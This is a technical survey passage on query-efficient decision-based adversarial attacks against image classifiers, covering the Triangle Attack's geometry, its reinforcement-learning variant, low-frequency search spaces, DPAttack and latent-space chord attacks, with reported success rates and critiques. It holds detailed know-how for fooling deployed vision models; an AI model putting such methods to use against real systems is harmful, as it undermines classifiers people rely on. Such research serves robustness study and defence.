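The source image x, the current adversarial point and the next one form a triangle. Let δ be the current point's distance from the source and δ_new the next point's. Let β be the angle at the source, which is how far the ray turns, and let α be the angle at the next point. The angle at the current point is then π − α − β.

By the law of sines, each side of a triangle is proportional to the sine of the angle opposite it. The side of length δ lies opposite the next point, and the side of length δ_new lies opposite the current point, so

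δ / sin α = δ_new / sin(π − α − β).

Since sin(π − s) = sin s for any angle s, this gives

δ_new / δ = sin(α + β) / sin α = cos β + cot α · sin β.

The longer of two sides always lies opposite the larger angle. The perturbation therefore shrinks exactly when π − α − β is less than α, or

β + 2α > π.

If the two sides of this condition are equal, the triangle is isosceles and the distance stays the same.

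With the unit vectors u and v as in the previous section, the next point is

x + δ(cos β + cot α · sin β)(u cos β + v sin β).

Wang and colleagues observe that such a triangle exists for every iterative attack. Any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, so the observation contains no information about the classifier. The condition on the angles guarantees that a candidate point is closer to the source, but only a query can show whether it is adversarial. Choosing α and β amounts to choosing a direction and a distance, so any reduction in queries has to come from which points the attack tests and how soon it switches to another plane.

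### Arcs through the same two points

At α = 90°, cot α is zero and the ratio δ_new/δ is cos β, which gives SurFree's circle. For any fixed α, the segment joining the source and the current point subtends the same angle α at every possible new point. By the inscribed angle theorem, the new points on one side of the segment therefore lie on a circular arc through its two ends, with radius δ/(2 sin α). An α above 90° gives a flatter arc inside SurFree's circle, and an α below 90° gives one that bulges outside it.

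The attack keeps α within 0.1 radians (5.7°) of a right angle. In each plane it first tries β = π/16 (11.25°), unless the condition for shrinking requires a larger angle. When α is at its minimum, π/2 − 0.1, the smallest β allowed is 0.2 radians. At that β the triangle is isosceles and the ratio is exactly 1, so a success on the first test brings no improvement by itself.

| α | First β | Ratio at the first β | Ratio at β = 45° | Greatest height of the arc |
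|---|---|---|---|---|
| π/2 − 0.1 (84.3°) | 0.2 (11.46°) | 1.000 | 0.778 | 0.55δ |
| π/2 (90°) | π/16 (11.25°) | 0.981 | 0.707 | 0.50δ |
| π/2 + 0.1 (95.7°) | π/16 (11.25°) | 0.961 | 0.636 | 0.45δ |

A larger α thus demands more from each successful step. On a flat boundary it is possible to work out how much more. Suppose the current point lies on the boundary, and let φ be the angle between the current ray and the shortest ray to the boundary within the plane. The source, the current point and the nearest boundary point form a right-angled triangle, so the boundary makes an angle of 90° − φ at the current point with the line back to the source. The step to the next point makes an angle of 180° − α − β with the same line. The next point is adversarial when the step's angle is at least as large as the boundary's, which means

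φ ≥ α + β − 90°.

With the first β in the table, the plane must offer a φ of at least 5.7°, 11.3° or 17.0°, depending on α.

If the attack could search an arc perfectly, the choice of α would hardly affect the result. The search would stop at α + β = 90° + φ, where the ratio is cos φ / sin α. The best possible ratio in the plane is cos φ, and 1/sin α is at most 1.005 in the allowed range, so the ratio would be at most 0.5% above the best possible. The value of α matters mainly because the attack's search is coarse and its first test determines whether it searches the plane at all.

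### The search in one plane

Like SurFree, the attack starts from a random perturbation that a binary search has moved close to the boundary. It sets α to 90° and then repeats four steps.

1. **Draw a plane.** It draws a random direction from the lowest tenth of the image's frequencies. This direction and the line from the source to the current point determine the plane.
2. **Test both sides.** It queries the point at the smallest allowed β. If that fails, it queries the mirror image at −β. If both fail, it abandons the plane.
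3. **Enlarge the turn.** After a success, it halves the interval between that β and the largest allowed one twice. At each midpoint it tests β and, if necessary, −β. A success moves the search to larger angles, closer to the source, and a double failure moves it back.
4. **Adjust α.** A success raises α by γ = 0.01 radians. A failure lowers it by λγ = 0.0005 radians, where λ = 0.05. The attack makes these changes as it goes and never lets α move more than τ = 0.1 from π/2.

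β can be at most 90° or 180° − α, whichever is smaller. At 180° − α the triangle collapses and the next point coincides with the source. A turn of more than 90° would put the next point on the far side of the source.

A plane that passes the first test has four possible outcomes after two halvings. The table assumes α = 90° and ignores the small changes in α during the search.

| Midpoints tested | Largest successful β | δ_new / δ |
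|---|---|---|
| 50.6° fails, 30.9° fails | 11.25° | 0.981 |
| 50.6° fails, 30.9° succeeds | 30.9° | 0.858 |
| 50.6° succeeds, 70.3° fails | 50.6° | 0.634 |
| 50.6° succeeds, 70.3° succeeds | 70.3° | 0.337 |

In the earlier example of a flat boundary with D = 1, δ = 10 and n·v = 0.1, the best ray is at 45° to the current one. The Triangle Attack succeeds at 11.25°, then fails at 50.6° on both sides, then succeeds at 30.9°. If it tries the correct side first, it uses four queries to reduce the distance from 10 to 8.58. A perfect search of the circle would reach 7.07 but would need more queries.

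The Triangle Attack uses two queries on a plane it abandons and three to six on a useful one. With 1,000 queries, it can therefore try about 170 to 500 planes. SurFree uses six queries on each plane it abandons, so when most planes fail, the Triangle Attack can try about three times as many.

The last line of the published pseudocode computes the new point from the updated α, so the point it keeps differs slightly from the one it queried. An implementation therefore has to store the last point that tested adversarial.

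A success raises α by 20 times as much as a failure lowers it because, as Wang and colleagues explain, failures are much more common. α therefore rises overall if more than one test in 21 succeeds and falls if fewer do. Starting from 90°, ten successes in a row would bring α to the top of its range, while 200 failures in a row would bring it to the bottom.

There is little evidence that this rule helps. In tests on ResNet-18, γ = 0.01 generally worked better than 0.005 or 0.05, and λ = 0.05 worked best among the values tried. As Wang and colleagues widened the allowed range of α by raising τ from 0.05 to 0.5, the success rate fell, most clearly at the strictest perturbation threshold. They report no run with α fixed at 90°, which would show whether adjusting it helps.

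### Results within 1,000 queries

Wang and colleagues compared the Triangle Attack with seven others in the untargeted setting, using 200 ImageNet photographs and five convolutional networks. Every attack used the same method to find its starting point. Each cell in the table gives the Triangle Attack's success rate in percent after 1,000 queries, followed by the highest rate among the other seven. Their paper lists all the rates.

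| Attacked classifier | RMSE 0.1 | RMSE 0.05 | RMSE 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100.0; SurFree 99.5 | 95.0; GeoDA 94.0 | 44.5; SurFree 39.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 96.5; GeoDA 89.0 | 81.5; SurFree 67.5 | 30.0; SurFree 24.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 100.0; GeoDA 99.5 | 94.0; GeoDA 90.0 | 51.5; SurFree 36.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 99.0; GeoDA 98.0 | 88.5; GeoDA 81.5 | 40.0; SurFree 27.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.5; GeoDA 100.0 | 92.5; GeoDA 84.5 | 43.5; SurFree 29.0 |

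The Triangle Attack has the highest success rate in 14 of the 15 cells. At an RMSE of 0.1, most of the differences amount to one or two photographs, since each photograph counts for half a percentage point. The lead is more convincing at an RMSE of 0.01, where it ranges from 5 to 15.5 points. Attacks that estimate a normal in the full pixel space did much worse. For example, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 51.0% of the photographs on ResNet-18 at an RMSE of 0.05.

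Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 photographs only on VGG-16, where the Triangle Attack had a modest lead over SurFree. It succeeded on 99.6%, 93.9% and 39.7% of the photographs at the three thresholds, compared with 98.4%, 90.2% and 36.5% for SurFree. At the strictest threshold, the lead was 3.2 points, down from 5.0 in the earlier comparison, and the two success rates each have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

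These rates depend on the search space. On ResNet-18, the attack reached an RMSE of 0.05 on 94.0% of photographs when it searched low frequencies, but on only 17.5% when it searched pixel values. The triangle rule alone therefore does not explain the attack's efficiency.

The attack's success rate also varies more across a wider set of classifiers than across the original five. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Corrections and the Leveraging of Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Triangle Attack*, tested it on nine ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 photographs for each. Within 1,000 queries at an RMSE of 0.05, it succeeded on 82.6% to 92.3% of photographs for the original five. The rate was only 51.1% on ViT-L, a large vision transformer, and 53.6% on BiT-M, a large convolutional network. On ViT-B, a smaller transformer, it was 86.6%, within the range of the original five, so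 the type of architecture does not explain the difference.

Wang and colleagues described Inception-v3 as more robust than the other networks. In the larger test, it was the easiest of the nine networks to attack at an RMSE of 0.01. The success rate was 46.6%, compared with the 30.0% that Wang and colleagues measured. A change of photographs, weights or preprocessing can reverse the order, so neither ranking is a reliable guide to the network's robustness.

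On CIFAR-10, Meng and colleagues tested the Triangle Attack against an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The attack reached an RMSE of 0.05 on 55.6% of images for the ordinary network and 20.3% for the adversarially trained one.

### Staying off the boundary

Most of the attacks described so far run a binary search back to the boundary in every iteration. Wang and colleagues tested whether this would help the Triangle Attack by adding a binary search toward the boundary after each successful triangle and varying the number of halvings. The success rate within 1,000 queries was highest with no halvings and fell steadily as they added more, especially at an RMSE of 0.01. The extra halvings brought each point closer to the source but left fewer queries for new planes.

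The geometry also suggests that moving the current point onto the boundary can make the next step fail, because a point inside the adversarial region leaves more room for success. If α = 90°, the boundary is flat and the current ray is already the best one in the plane, a current point 4% further out than the boundary passes the first test, but a point on the boundary fails it. Not every such success is useful, though. This one shortens the perturbation by 1.9% but turns the ray away from the best direction, whereas a binary search along the old ray would have shortened the perturbation by nearly 4%.

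Wang and colleagues suggest that most decision-based attacks may not need to return to the boundary. Their experiment supports this only for attacks that don't estimate a normal. HopSkipJumpAttack and CGBA need a point near the boundary to begin their next estimate of the normal, because their offsets give no information elsewhere.

### Where the attack stalls

The Triangle Attack makes most of its progress early. On ResNet-18 it succeeded on 51.5% of photographs at an RMSE of 0.01 after 1,000 queries, and on no more than 60% after 10,000. Wang and colleagues accept this limit because they designed the attack for small query budgets. They note that other attacks without gradient estimation also fall behind QEBA when more queries are available.

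The fixed minimum for β is a likely explanation. Every step must turn the ray by at least 11.25°, however small the remaining improvement. By the flat-boundary condition, an attack that starts on the boundary can improve within a plane only if the best ray is at least 5.6° from the current one, even after α has decreased to a suitable value. SurFree has no such limit because its angles shrink after each failure.

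Planes with a large enough φ become rare as the attack reduces the current distance δ. On a flat boundary with normal n, tan φ = (n·v)δ/D, where v is the search direction and D is the smallest possible distance. For a typical random direction in a 224×224 colour image, n·v = 0.0026, so φ exceeds 5.6° only while δ is more than about 38 times D. The attack can get closer than this because some random directions have a much larger n·v than is typical, and low-frequency directions also tend to have a larger n·v.

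The same calculation gives a limit of about 5.5 times the smallest distance for typical directions in CIFAR-10 images, which have only 3,072 pixel values. Reza and colleagues ran the Triangle Attack on CIFAR-10 in the full pixel space against PreActResNet-18. The table gives median l2 distances.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle Attack | 0.621 | 0.469 | 0.433 | 0.406 |
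| SurFree | 0.428 | 0.204 | 0.163 | 0.140 |
| CGBA | 0.409 | 0.184 | 0.152 | 0.135 |

The Triangle Attack's final distance was three times CGBA's, although it had reduced the distance somewhat more than the calculation for typical directions allows. It was behind SurFree from the start, which is less surprising given its poor results in pixel space on ImageNet. Its levelling off is harder to attribute to the search space alone, because SurFree searched the same space and kept improving.

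A later ImageNet comparison, *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026), found the same pattern with the attack in its intended form. It ran several attacks for 30,000 queries on 200 photographs, using the original code and parameters. On ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, the Triangle Attack had the smallest median distance up to about 3,000 queries, after which the paper's own evolutionary search was best. CGBA-H led from 2,000 queries on VGG-16 and at every budget on ViT. The paper also summarised each run by adding up the distance multiplied by the query count, which gives most weight to the later part of the run. Averaged over seven ImageNet classifiers, the Triangle Attack's total was 257,215, compared with 186,050 for HopSkipJumpAttack, whose early progress is much slower.

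Wang and colleagues tested one remedy, a hybrid called TAG that runs the Triangle Attack for 2,000 queries and then uses QEBA's gradient estimation. At an RMSE of 0.01, TAG succeeded on 95% of photographs with 7,000 queries, while the best of the other attacks reached 92% with 9,000.

This is good evidence that the stall comes from the Triangle Attack's step rule and not from images that no attack could handle. It is weaker evidence that the Triangle Attack is the best attack to start with, because SurFree is also fast at first and slow later. Wang and colleagues did not report a hybrid that starts with SurFree or one that switches at a different point.

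### Does a smaller α make success more likely?

The rule for adjusting α is based on a proposition about triangles with the same β. According to Wang and colleagues, a larger α leads to a smaller perturbation, while a smaller α makes it easier to find an adversarial example. The claim about perturbation size is always true, because cot α and therefore the ratio cos β + cot α · sin β fall as α rises.

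A smaller α does not always make an adversarial candidate easier to find. With β fixed, the candidate lies on a fixed ray, and lowering α moves it further from the source. If the ray stays adversarial once it has crossed the boundary, as it does when the boundary is flat, lowering α can never turn a success into a failure. But if the ray passes through a thin adversarial region and comes out again, lowering α can move the candidate past that region.

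Meng and colleagues use such boundaries to build two counterexamples, which they present as drawings. As a numerical example, on a ray at β = 45°, the allowed range of α covers distances from 0.636δ to 0.778δ.

Suppose the points on the ray are adversarial from 0.65δ to 0.68δ and again from 0.75δ outward. An attack that starts at 0.778δ succeeds and raises α until its candidate falls below 0.75δ and fails, then lowers α again. It settles near 0.75δ and never finds the closer adversarial points, although an α of π/2 + 0.05 would place the candidate among them, at 0.672δ.

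In the more extreme case, only the stretch from 0.65δ to 0.68δ is adversarial. An attack that starts at α = 90° tests the point at 0.707δ and fails. The rule then lowers α, which moves the candidate outward, away from the adversarial stretch. Meng and colleagues conclude that the attack can use up all its queries this way, even though raising α would have worked.

The counterexamples disprove the proposition as a general statement, but the practical damage is smaller than they suggest. In both, the attack stays on one ray, whereas the real algorithm changes β within a plane and abandons the plane after two failures on the first test. A failure there lowers α by 0.0005 radians, which hardly affects the next plane. The attack also has an adversarial point from the start, so at worst it stops improving.

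The range of α further limits this problem. Varying α over its full range moves the candidate by only about 4% of δ at β = 11.25°, rising to 14% at 45°, and the rule can mislead the attack only if the ray enters or leaves the adversarial region within that stretch. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Meng and colleagues measured how often this happens with real boundaries. Thin regions are probably more common in targeted attacks, where curvature is higher, but the published tests of the Triangle Attack are all untargeted.

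### Learning when to change α

Meng and colleagues replace the fixed rule with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Their version, Triangle Attack with Reinforcement Learning (TARL), leaves the choice of planes and the search over β unchanged. It divides the allowed range of α into steps and keeps a table with a row for each value of α and a column for each of the two actions, raising α and lowering α. Each entry Q(α, a) starts at zero and estimates the future reward for taking action a at that α.

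After a query, the attack receives a reward r and has moved from α to α′. The usual Q-learning update is

Q(α, a) ← Q(α, a) + η[r + κ · max Q(α′, a′) − Q(α, a)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available at α′. The learning rate η sets how far each result changes the entry, and the discount factor κ sets how much later rewards count. The attack usually takes the action with the higher entry and sometimes takes another to explore.

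Meng and colleagues describe the reward in two incompatible ways. In the text, the reward for an adversarial point is 1/l2, the inverse of its distance from the source, and the reward for a failure is 0. In the pseudocode, the reward for an adversarial point is minus its distance. Every success would then score worse than a failure, and the attack would learn to avoid adversarial points. They presumably intended the version in the text.

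Even with that reward, the table is not well suited to the problem in the counterexamples. Its rows record α but not β or the plane, so it averages over boundaries of different shapes. The reward also grows as the perturbation shrinks, regardless of what the last action contributed, so late successes receive larger rewards than early ones. The method could still learn a useful average value of α for an image, but it has only a few hundred queries to do so.

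TARL with 500 queries performs almost as well as the Triangle Attack with 1,000. The table gives success rates averaged over the nine ImageNet classifiers.

| RMSE | Triangle Attack, 1,000 queries | TARL, 500 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.05 | 78.8% | 75.7% |
| 0.01 | 34.8% | 30.5% |

On the 200 photographs from the original tests, at an RMSE of 0.1, the two attacks tied on three of the five networks, and TARL was 0.5 and 2 points behind on the other two. The same comparison lists three wrong figures for GeoDA, which match another attack's figures in the original results. GeoDA's correct figure on ResNet-101 is 98.0% after 1,000 queries, higher than TARL's 97.0% after 500.

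These results do not show that reinforcement learning saved the queries, because Meng and colleagues never ran both attacks with the same query budget. The original attack gained little between 500 and 1,000 queries when Wang and colleagues tested it on 20 images against a commercial classifier. It reached an RMSE of 0.05 on 17 images at both budgets, and an RMSE of 0.01 on 12 images after 500 queries and 13 after 1,000. If the original attack levels off in the same way on the nine classifiers, it would match TARL at 500 queries without any change to its rule for α.

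TARL led on all nine classifiers only at an RMSE threshold of 0.5, by an average of 0.6 points. That threshold is too loose to measure robustness, because an attack could succeed by replacing any photograph with a plain mid-grey rectangle, as long as the classifier labelled it differently.

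## Low-frequency and other reduced search spaces

Much of the early progress of the Triangle Attack and CGBA comes from using low image frequencies. Both build their changes to the image from a limited set of slowly varying patterns, which leaves far fewer numbers to search over. The patterns usually come from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), but newer attacks also take them from the statistics of the source image or from a neural network trained to compress photographs.

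### The discrete cosine transform

The DCT, which JPEG compression also uses, writes an image as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. Take one colour channel X with n rows and n columns, both numbered from 0. The coefficient for the wave with vertical frequency j and horizontal frequency k is

V(j, k) = N_j N_k Σ_a Σ_b X(a, b) · cos[π(a + ½)j/n] · cos[π(b + ½)k/n],

where a and b run over the rows and columns, N₀ = √(1/n), and every other N is √(2/n). For a block of two by two pixels, each coefficient is half of a sum or difference. Suppose the top row is 0.6 and 0.4 and the bottom row is 0.5 and 0.1.

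| Coefficient | Calculation | Value | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(0, 0) | (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1)/2 | 0.8 | flat |
| V(0, 1) | (0.6 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.1)/2 | 0.3 | left brighter than right |
| V(1, 0) | (0.6 + 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.1)/2 | 0.2 | top brighter than bottom |
| V(1, 1) | (0.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.1)/2 | −0.1 | checkerboard |

The inverse transform recovers the pixels exactly; for example, the top-left pixel is (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1)/2 = 0.6. The transform also preserves l2 distances. Here, the squared pixel values and the squared coefficients both sum to 0.78. An attack therefore gets the same circles, triangles and angles whether it computes them on pixels or coefficients.

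Low frequencies are in the top-left corner of the table of coefficients. To draw a random low-frequency direction, an attack fills that corner with random numbers, sets every other coefficient to zero and applies the inverse transform to each colour channel. With a reduction factor of 4 per side, a common setting for CGBA, the corner for a 224×224 image is 56×56. This keeps 9,408 of the 150,528 coefficients across the three channels, or 6.25%. A factor of 8 keeps 2,352, or 1.6%. Because the factor applies to both sides, keeping the lowest tenth of the frequencies on each side would leave about 1% of the coefficients.

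### Where the restriction enters an attack

QEBA and CGBA restrict the random offsets around a boundary point to low frequencies, so the normal they estimate contains only low frequencies. SurFree does not estimate a normal, and instead restricts the random direction that determines its search plane. The Triangle Attack builds its triangles in DCT coordinates and changes only the lowest 10% of frequencies when it picks a new direction. Because the DCT preserves lengths and angles, using its coordinates affects the search only by limiting which coefficients may vary, which makes the method similar to SurFree's.

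None of these restrictions confines the whole perturbation to low frequencies, because the starting point may be ordinary pixel noise, but the high-frequency part shrinks as the attack proceeds. When a step on SurFree's circle turns the ray by an angle θ toward a low-frequency direction, it multiplies the total distance by cos θ and the high-frequency part by about cos² θ. An attack that reduces the distance tenfold through such steps therefore reduces the high-frequency share of the perturbation about tenfold.

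### Low-frequency noise in the Boundary Attack

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, first tested whether random low-frequency noise fools a classifier more often than noise of the same size from the full space. They added noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded how often ResNet-50 changed its label. Noise from the full space changed the label least often, and low-frequency noise with a reduction factor of about 8 changed it most often.

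A smaller space might also exclude the best perturbations. To measure this effect, they ran the white-box Carlini & Wagner attack with its perturbation confined to the corner. The l2 distances below are converted from the mean squared errors they report.

| Reduction per side | Coefficients | Success | l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 150,528 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 8 | 2,352 | 100% | 3.2 |
| 16 | 588 | 95.5% | 4.9 |
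| 32 | 147 | 56.0% | 4.8 |

With a factor of 8, an attack that can follow the gradient still succeeds every time, but its perturbations are about 1.6 times as large. At 32, the attack finds no adversarial example for many images. The average distance is slightly lower than at 16, probably only because it no longer includes the hardest images.

Guo and colleagues then replaced the Boundary Attack's pixel noise with low-frequency noise. Different frequencies work best for different images, so they started several runs with reduction factors from 4 to 32 and repeatedly dropped the less successful half. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, the median number of queries needed to reach an l2 distance of 12.3 fell from 4,020 to 1,128.

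Low frequencies may not account for all of this reduction in queries. The original attack uses two queries per step, one after the random move and one after the move toward the source. Guo and colleagues fixed the length of the random move, which made the first query unnecessary. If that halved the number of queries without affecting progress, the low-frequency noise would account for a factor of about 1.8 out of the 3.6. Guo and colleagues report that their method reduces queries by a factor of two to four, but the lower figure comes from NES, a targeted score-based attack whose median query count fell from 22,389 to 12,444.

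The low-frequency version also got past defences that clean up an image before classifying it. When the classifier first compressed each image as a JPEG or reduced its colour depth to 3 bits, the ordinary Boundary Attack made no progress, while the low-frequency version reduced the average mean squared error to about 0.001 (an RMSE of 0.03) after 30,000 queries. JPEG compression mostly removes fine detail, so it leaves slowly varying changes largely intact.

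### Other ways to build a small space

Brunner and colleagues made a similar change to the Boundary Attack using Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics. It consists mostly of low frequencies but has no sharp cut-off.

QEBA, from 2020, applied the idea to HopSkipJumpAttack's offsets and compared three kinds of subspace. The first consists of small random images enlarged to full size by interpolation, and the second is the low-frequency corner of the DCT. The third uses principal component analysis to find the few directions that account for most of the variation in gradients from surrogate models, so it uses information that the attacker did not get from queries.

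Some attacks with budgets below 1,000 queries use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all the results so far and uses it to choose the next query. The model becomes unreliable when there are too many coordinates, so these attacks search a small subspace.

Wavelets are another option, especially for large images. One level of a wavelet transform splits an image into fine details and a smoothed copy with half the height and width. After three levels, the smoothed copy has 1/64 as many values as the original image, the same reduction as a DCT corner with a factor of 8.

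### DPAttack: a starting direction from the image itself

DPAttack, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2026, is an untargeted attack designed for the l-infinity norm. Like RayS and ADBA, it moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount. Those attacks start with every value moved up, whereas DPAttack uses image frequencies to choose the starting directions.

1. **Split.** It converts the source image to one brightness channel and two colour channels, divides each into square blocks (8×8, for example) and applies the DCT to every block.
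2. **Measure.** For each frequency, it computes how much the coefficient varies from block to block.
3. **Draw.** It generates random noise with the same spread at each frequency, transforms the noise back to pixels and keeps only the signs.

None of this requires a query or a surrogate model. The idea came from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues added noise to one frequency at a time and measured how much the classifier's loss rose. The loss tended to rise most for the frequencies that vary most in ordinary photographs. On ViT-B-32, a vision transformer, the correlation between the rise in loss and this variation ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 across the three channels.

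The evidence is weaker for ResNet-50. Its correlations were 0.91 and 0.96 in the colour channels but only 0.03 in the brightness channel, which Liu and colleagues identify as by far the most sensitive of the three. So the match between image statistics and sensitivity can't explain much of DPAttack's success on that network. A comparison of starting directions on ResNet-50 suggests that coarse structure matters more. The table gives median distances to the decision boundary.

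| Starting direction | l-infinity | l2 |
|---|---|---|
| All values up, as in RayS | 0.533 | 150.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.341 | 46.7 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.364 | 54.2 |
| Randomly coloured squares | 0.083 | 32.1 |
| Alternating stretches of + and − | 0.072 | 27.2 |
| The image's frequency statistics | 0.069 | 26.1 |

Simple alternating stretches, which ignore the image, did almost as well as the frequency statistics by these medians. The statistics had a clearer advantage in mean l2 distance (28.9 versus 39.3), so they seem to help mainly by avoiding very poor starting points. Gaussian noise looks worse under the l-infinity norm partly because that norm counts only the largest entry of the noise.

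DPAttack uses queries to choose the block size, but not to draw the direction. It draws one direction for each candidate size and tests them all at the same radius. If any succeed, it drops the others and halves the radius. If all fail, it raises the radius. The selection takes about 15 queries on standard classifiers and 25 on adversarially trained ones. The attack then compares the remaining direction with a second one, made from randomly coloured squares smoothed by a wavelet transform, and continues with whichever has the shorter ray.

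### Keeping the pattern whole

A direction drawn this way contains many runs, which are stretches of neighbouring values with the same sign. The equal blocks that RayS and ADBA flip often split these runs. Suppose the starting direction is + + + − − − − + and only the first three signs are wrong. Flipping the first half of the list corrects those three but makes the fourth wrong, whereas flipping the first run changes only the three wrong signs.

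On ImageNet, DPAttack therefore never splits a run. With block sizes of 4, 8 and 16, an ImageNet image has roughly 20,000, 11,000 and 6,000 runs, compared with 150,528 separate values. The attack merges the runs into large groups, flips the groups in pairs as ADBA does, and then moves to smaller groups. When only one candidate in a pair is adversarial, DPAttack also compares it with an earlier candidate it has stored.

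Liu and colleagues compared the search direction with the true gradient, which an attacker could not see. On average over 1,000 ImageNet images, the current direction matched the gradient's signs more closely when the search followed runs than when it used equal blocks.

### What the guarantees assume

Liu and colleagues also offer theorems to explain these results. One gives a lower bound on how well the starting signs agree with the signs of the true gradient, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The bound is

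the average of (2/π) · arcsin ρ_i, minus ε,

where ρ_i is the correlation at pixel value i between the starting noise and a random stand-in for the gradient, and ε allows for differences between the stand-in and the real gradient. Liu and colleagues conclude that the expected agreement is positive, while that of ordinary random noise is zero.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that the correlations are positive on average. But DPAttack draws its noise without any information about the gradient, and any noise pattern is as likely as its negative. The two have opposite correlations with the gradient, so the expected correlation is zero whatever frequencies the noise contains. Well-chosen frequencies can increase the magnitude of the correlation, which would still help an attack that tests its candidates, but the theorem does not show this.

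Two more theorems compare following runs with using equal blocks. Under the first, following runs gives at least as much expected agreement with the gradient's signs after any number of queries. The second concerns how many queries are needed to find the signs in a stretch B of the gradient where the sign is constant. Equal blocks need on the order of log₂(d/|B|) queries, where d is the number of pixel values and |B| is the length of the stretch, while following runs needs a number proportional to how many runs overlap B.

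Both theorems assume that the gradient's signs come in coherent stretches and that the starting runs match those signs more often than chance. Among the largest 2% of gradient values, Liu and colleagues found that the stretches averaged only about one value in convolutional networks and two in transformers. They take this as support for the second theorem, since only about one run overlaps each stretch, compared with log₂(150,528), which is about 17. But DPAttack flips only whole runs, so if a run covers stretches with different signs, some of its signs will be wrong. The attack can reach a useful approximation of the signs quickly, but it cannot recover them all without splitting runs.

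The proof of the first search theorem has another gap, because it assumes that the gains from flipping two neighbouring runs oppose each other when the runs have opposite signs. If both runs are wrong, both flips help. The support for following runs therefore comes from the experiments.

### DPAttack's results at low budgets

The table gives success rates in percent for attacks on ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet photographs and a limit of 0.05 per pixel value.

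| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack, fixed block size | DPAttack, block size chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 0 | 20.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 37.0 | 39.5 |
| 50 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 51.5 | 55.0 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 62.0 | 66.0 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 95.5 | 97.5 |

The successes at five queries come from the starting direction alone. Halving the radius from 1 gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.031, so the fifth query is the first below the limit of 0.05. For about a fifth of the photographs, the starting direction already succeeded at that radius. The fixed version has an advantage here because Liu and colleagues gave it the block size with the best average success rate and did not count the queries needed to find it.

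DPAttack's lead over ADBA in success rate shrinks from 32.5 percentage points at 50 queries to 4 at 1,000. The gain at 50 queries varies between networks. On RegNet, the version that chooses its block size succeeded on 65.0% of photographs, compared with 20.5% for ADBA. On ConvNeXt, it succeeded on 18.5%, compared with 4.5% for ADBA, and by 500 queries it had fallen behind, at 68.0% versus 72.5%. After 1,000 queries on an adversarially trained network, the two versions of DPAttack reached 50.5% and 48.5%, while ADBA reached 45.0%.

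In ablation tests on ViT-B-32, replacing the run-based search with ADBA's equal blocks changed the success rate by at most 2.5 points up to 100 queries, but lowered it by 11 points at 300. At 500 queries, the new starting direction with ADBA's search reached 77.0%, hardly better than the 75.5% from starting with every value up. With the run-based search instead, it reached 85.5%. So the starting direction accounts for most of the early gain, and later helps mainly by giving the search a pattern to follow.

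DPAttack also led in l2 tests, although part of that lead may reflect weak results for its competitors. On ResNet-50, it found adversarial examples within a distance of 5 for 44.5% of photographs after 1,000 queries, compared with 26.0% for SurFree and 18.0% for CGBA. CGBA reached only 34.0% after 5,000 queries. Reza and colleagues measured a median distance of 1.44 for CGBA with the same number of queries and the same architecture, which would put well over half the images within 5. Different weights or settings could explain the discrepancy.

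### Searching the latent space of an autoencoder

The DCT uses the same waves for every kind of image, whereas an autoencoder learns a compressed representation from examples. Its encoder E turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent vector, and its decoder G turns the latent vector back into an image. Small changes to the latent vector tend to alter the decoded image in ways that have the kind of structure found in the training images.

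*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* moves CGBA's circular search into this latent space. The attack encodes the source image x as z₀ = E(x) and estimates a normal from random offsets to the latent vector, starting with 30 per iteration. It then searches a semicircle between z₀ and the current latent boundary point. A second version, LGC-H, stops earlier on the semicircle, as CGBA-H does.

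Decoding a latent vector directly would give a blurred image, because the autoencoder loses fine detail. For each latent vector z it wants to test, the attack therefore queries

x + G(z) − G(z₀),

with pixel values clipped to the valid range. At z = z₀ the two decoded images cancel and the result is exactly the source image. Elsewhere, the attack adds only the difference between the two decoded images, so the original detail remains. CGBA's guarantee that the perturbation never grows holds only in latent space here. The decoder is nonlinear, so the corresponding distance between images can still grow.

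The paper proves that the set of all such differences has dimension at most 2k, where k is the length of the latent vector, and describes this as doubling the search space. The 2k bound applies when both latent vectors vary. During an attack on one image, z₀ is fixed, so the reachable differences still have at most k dimensions. Adding the difference to the source is useful because it preserves the source's detail.

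The table gives median l2 distances after 5,000 queries, using 200 ImageNet photographs or pairs for each classifier.

| Attacked classifier and goal | HopSkipJumpAttack | CGBA | CGBA-H | Latent Geometric Chords | LGC-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 5.8 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| ViT, untargeted | 5.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 34.5 | 80.9 | 60.4 | 22.2 | 34.0 |
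| ViT, targeted | 17.8 | 21.5 | 18.3 | 10.7 | 17.0 |

Latent Geometric Chords did best in three of the four cases. The paper's headline claim is a sixfold reduction in mean distance for targeted attacks on ResNet-50, from 77.9 with CGBA to 12.8 after 10,000 queries. HopSkipJumpAttack reached 21.6 in the same test, so the reduction relative to the best competitor was about 1.7-fold.

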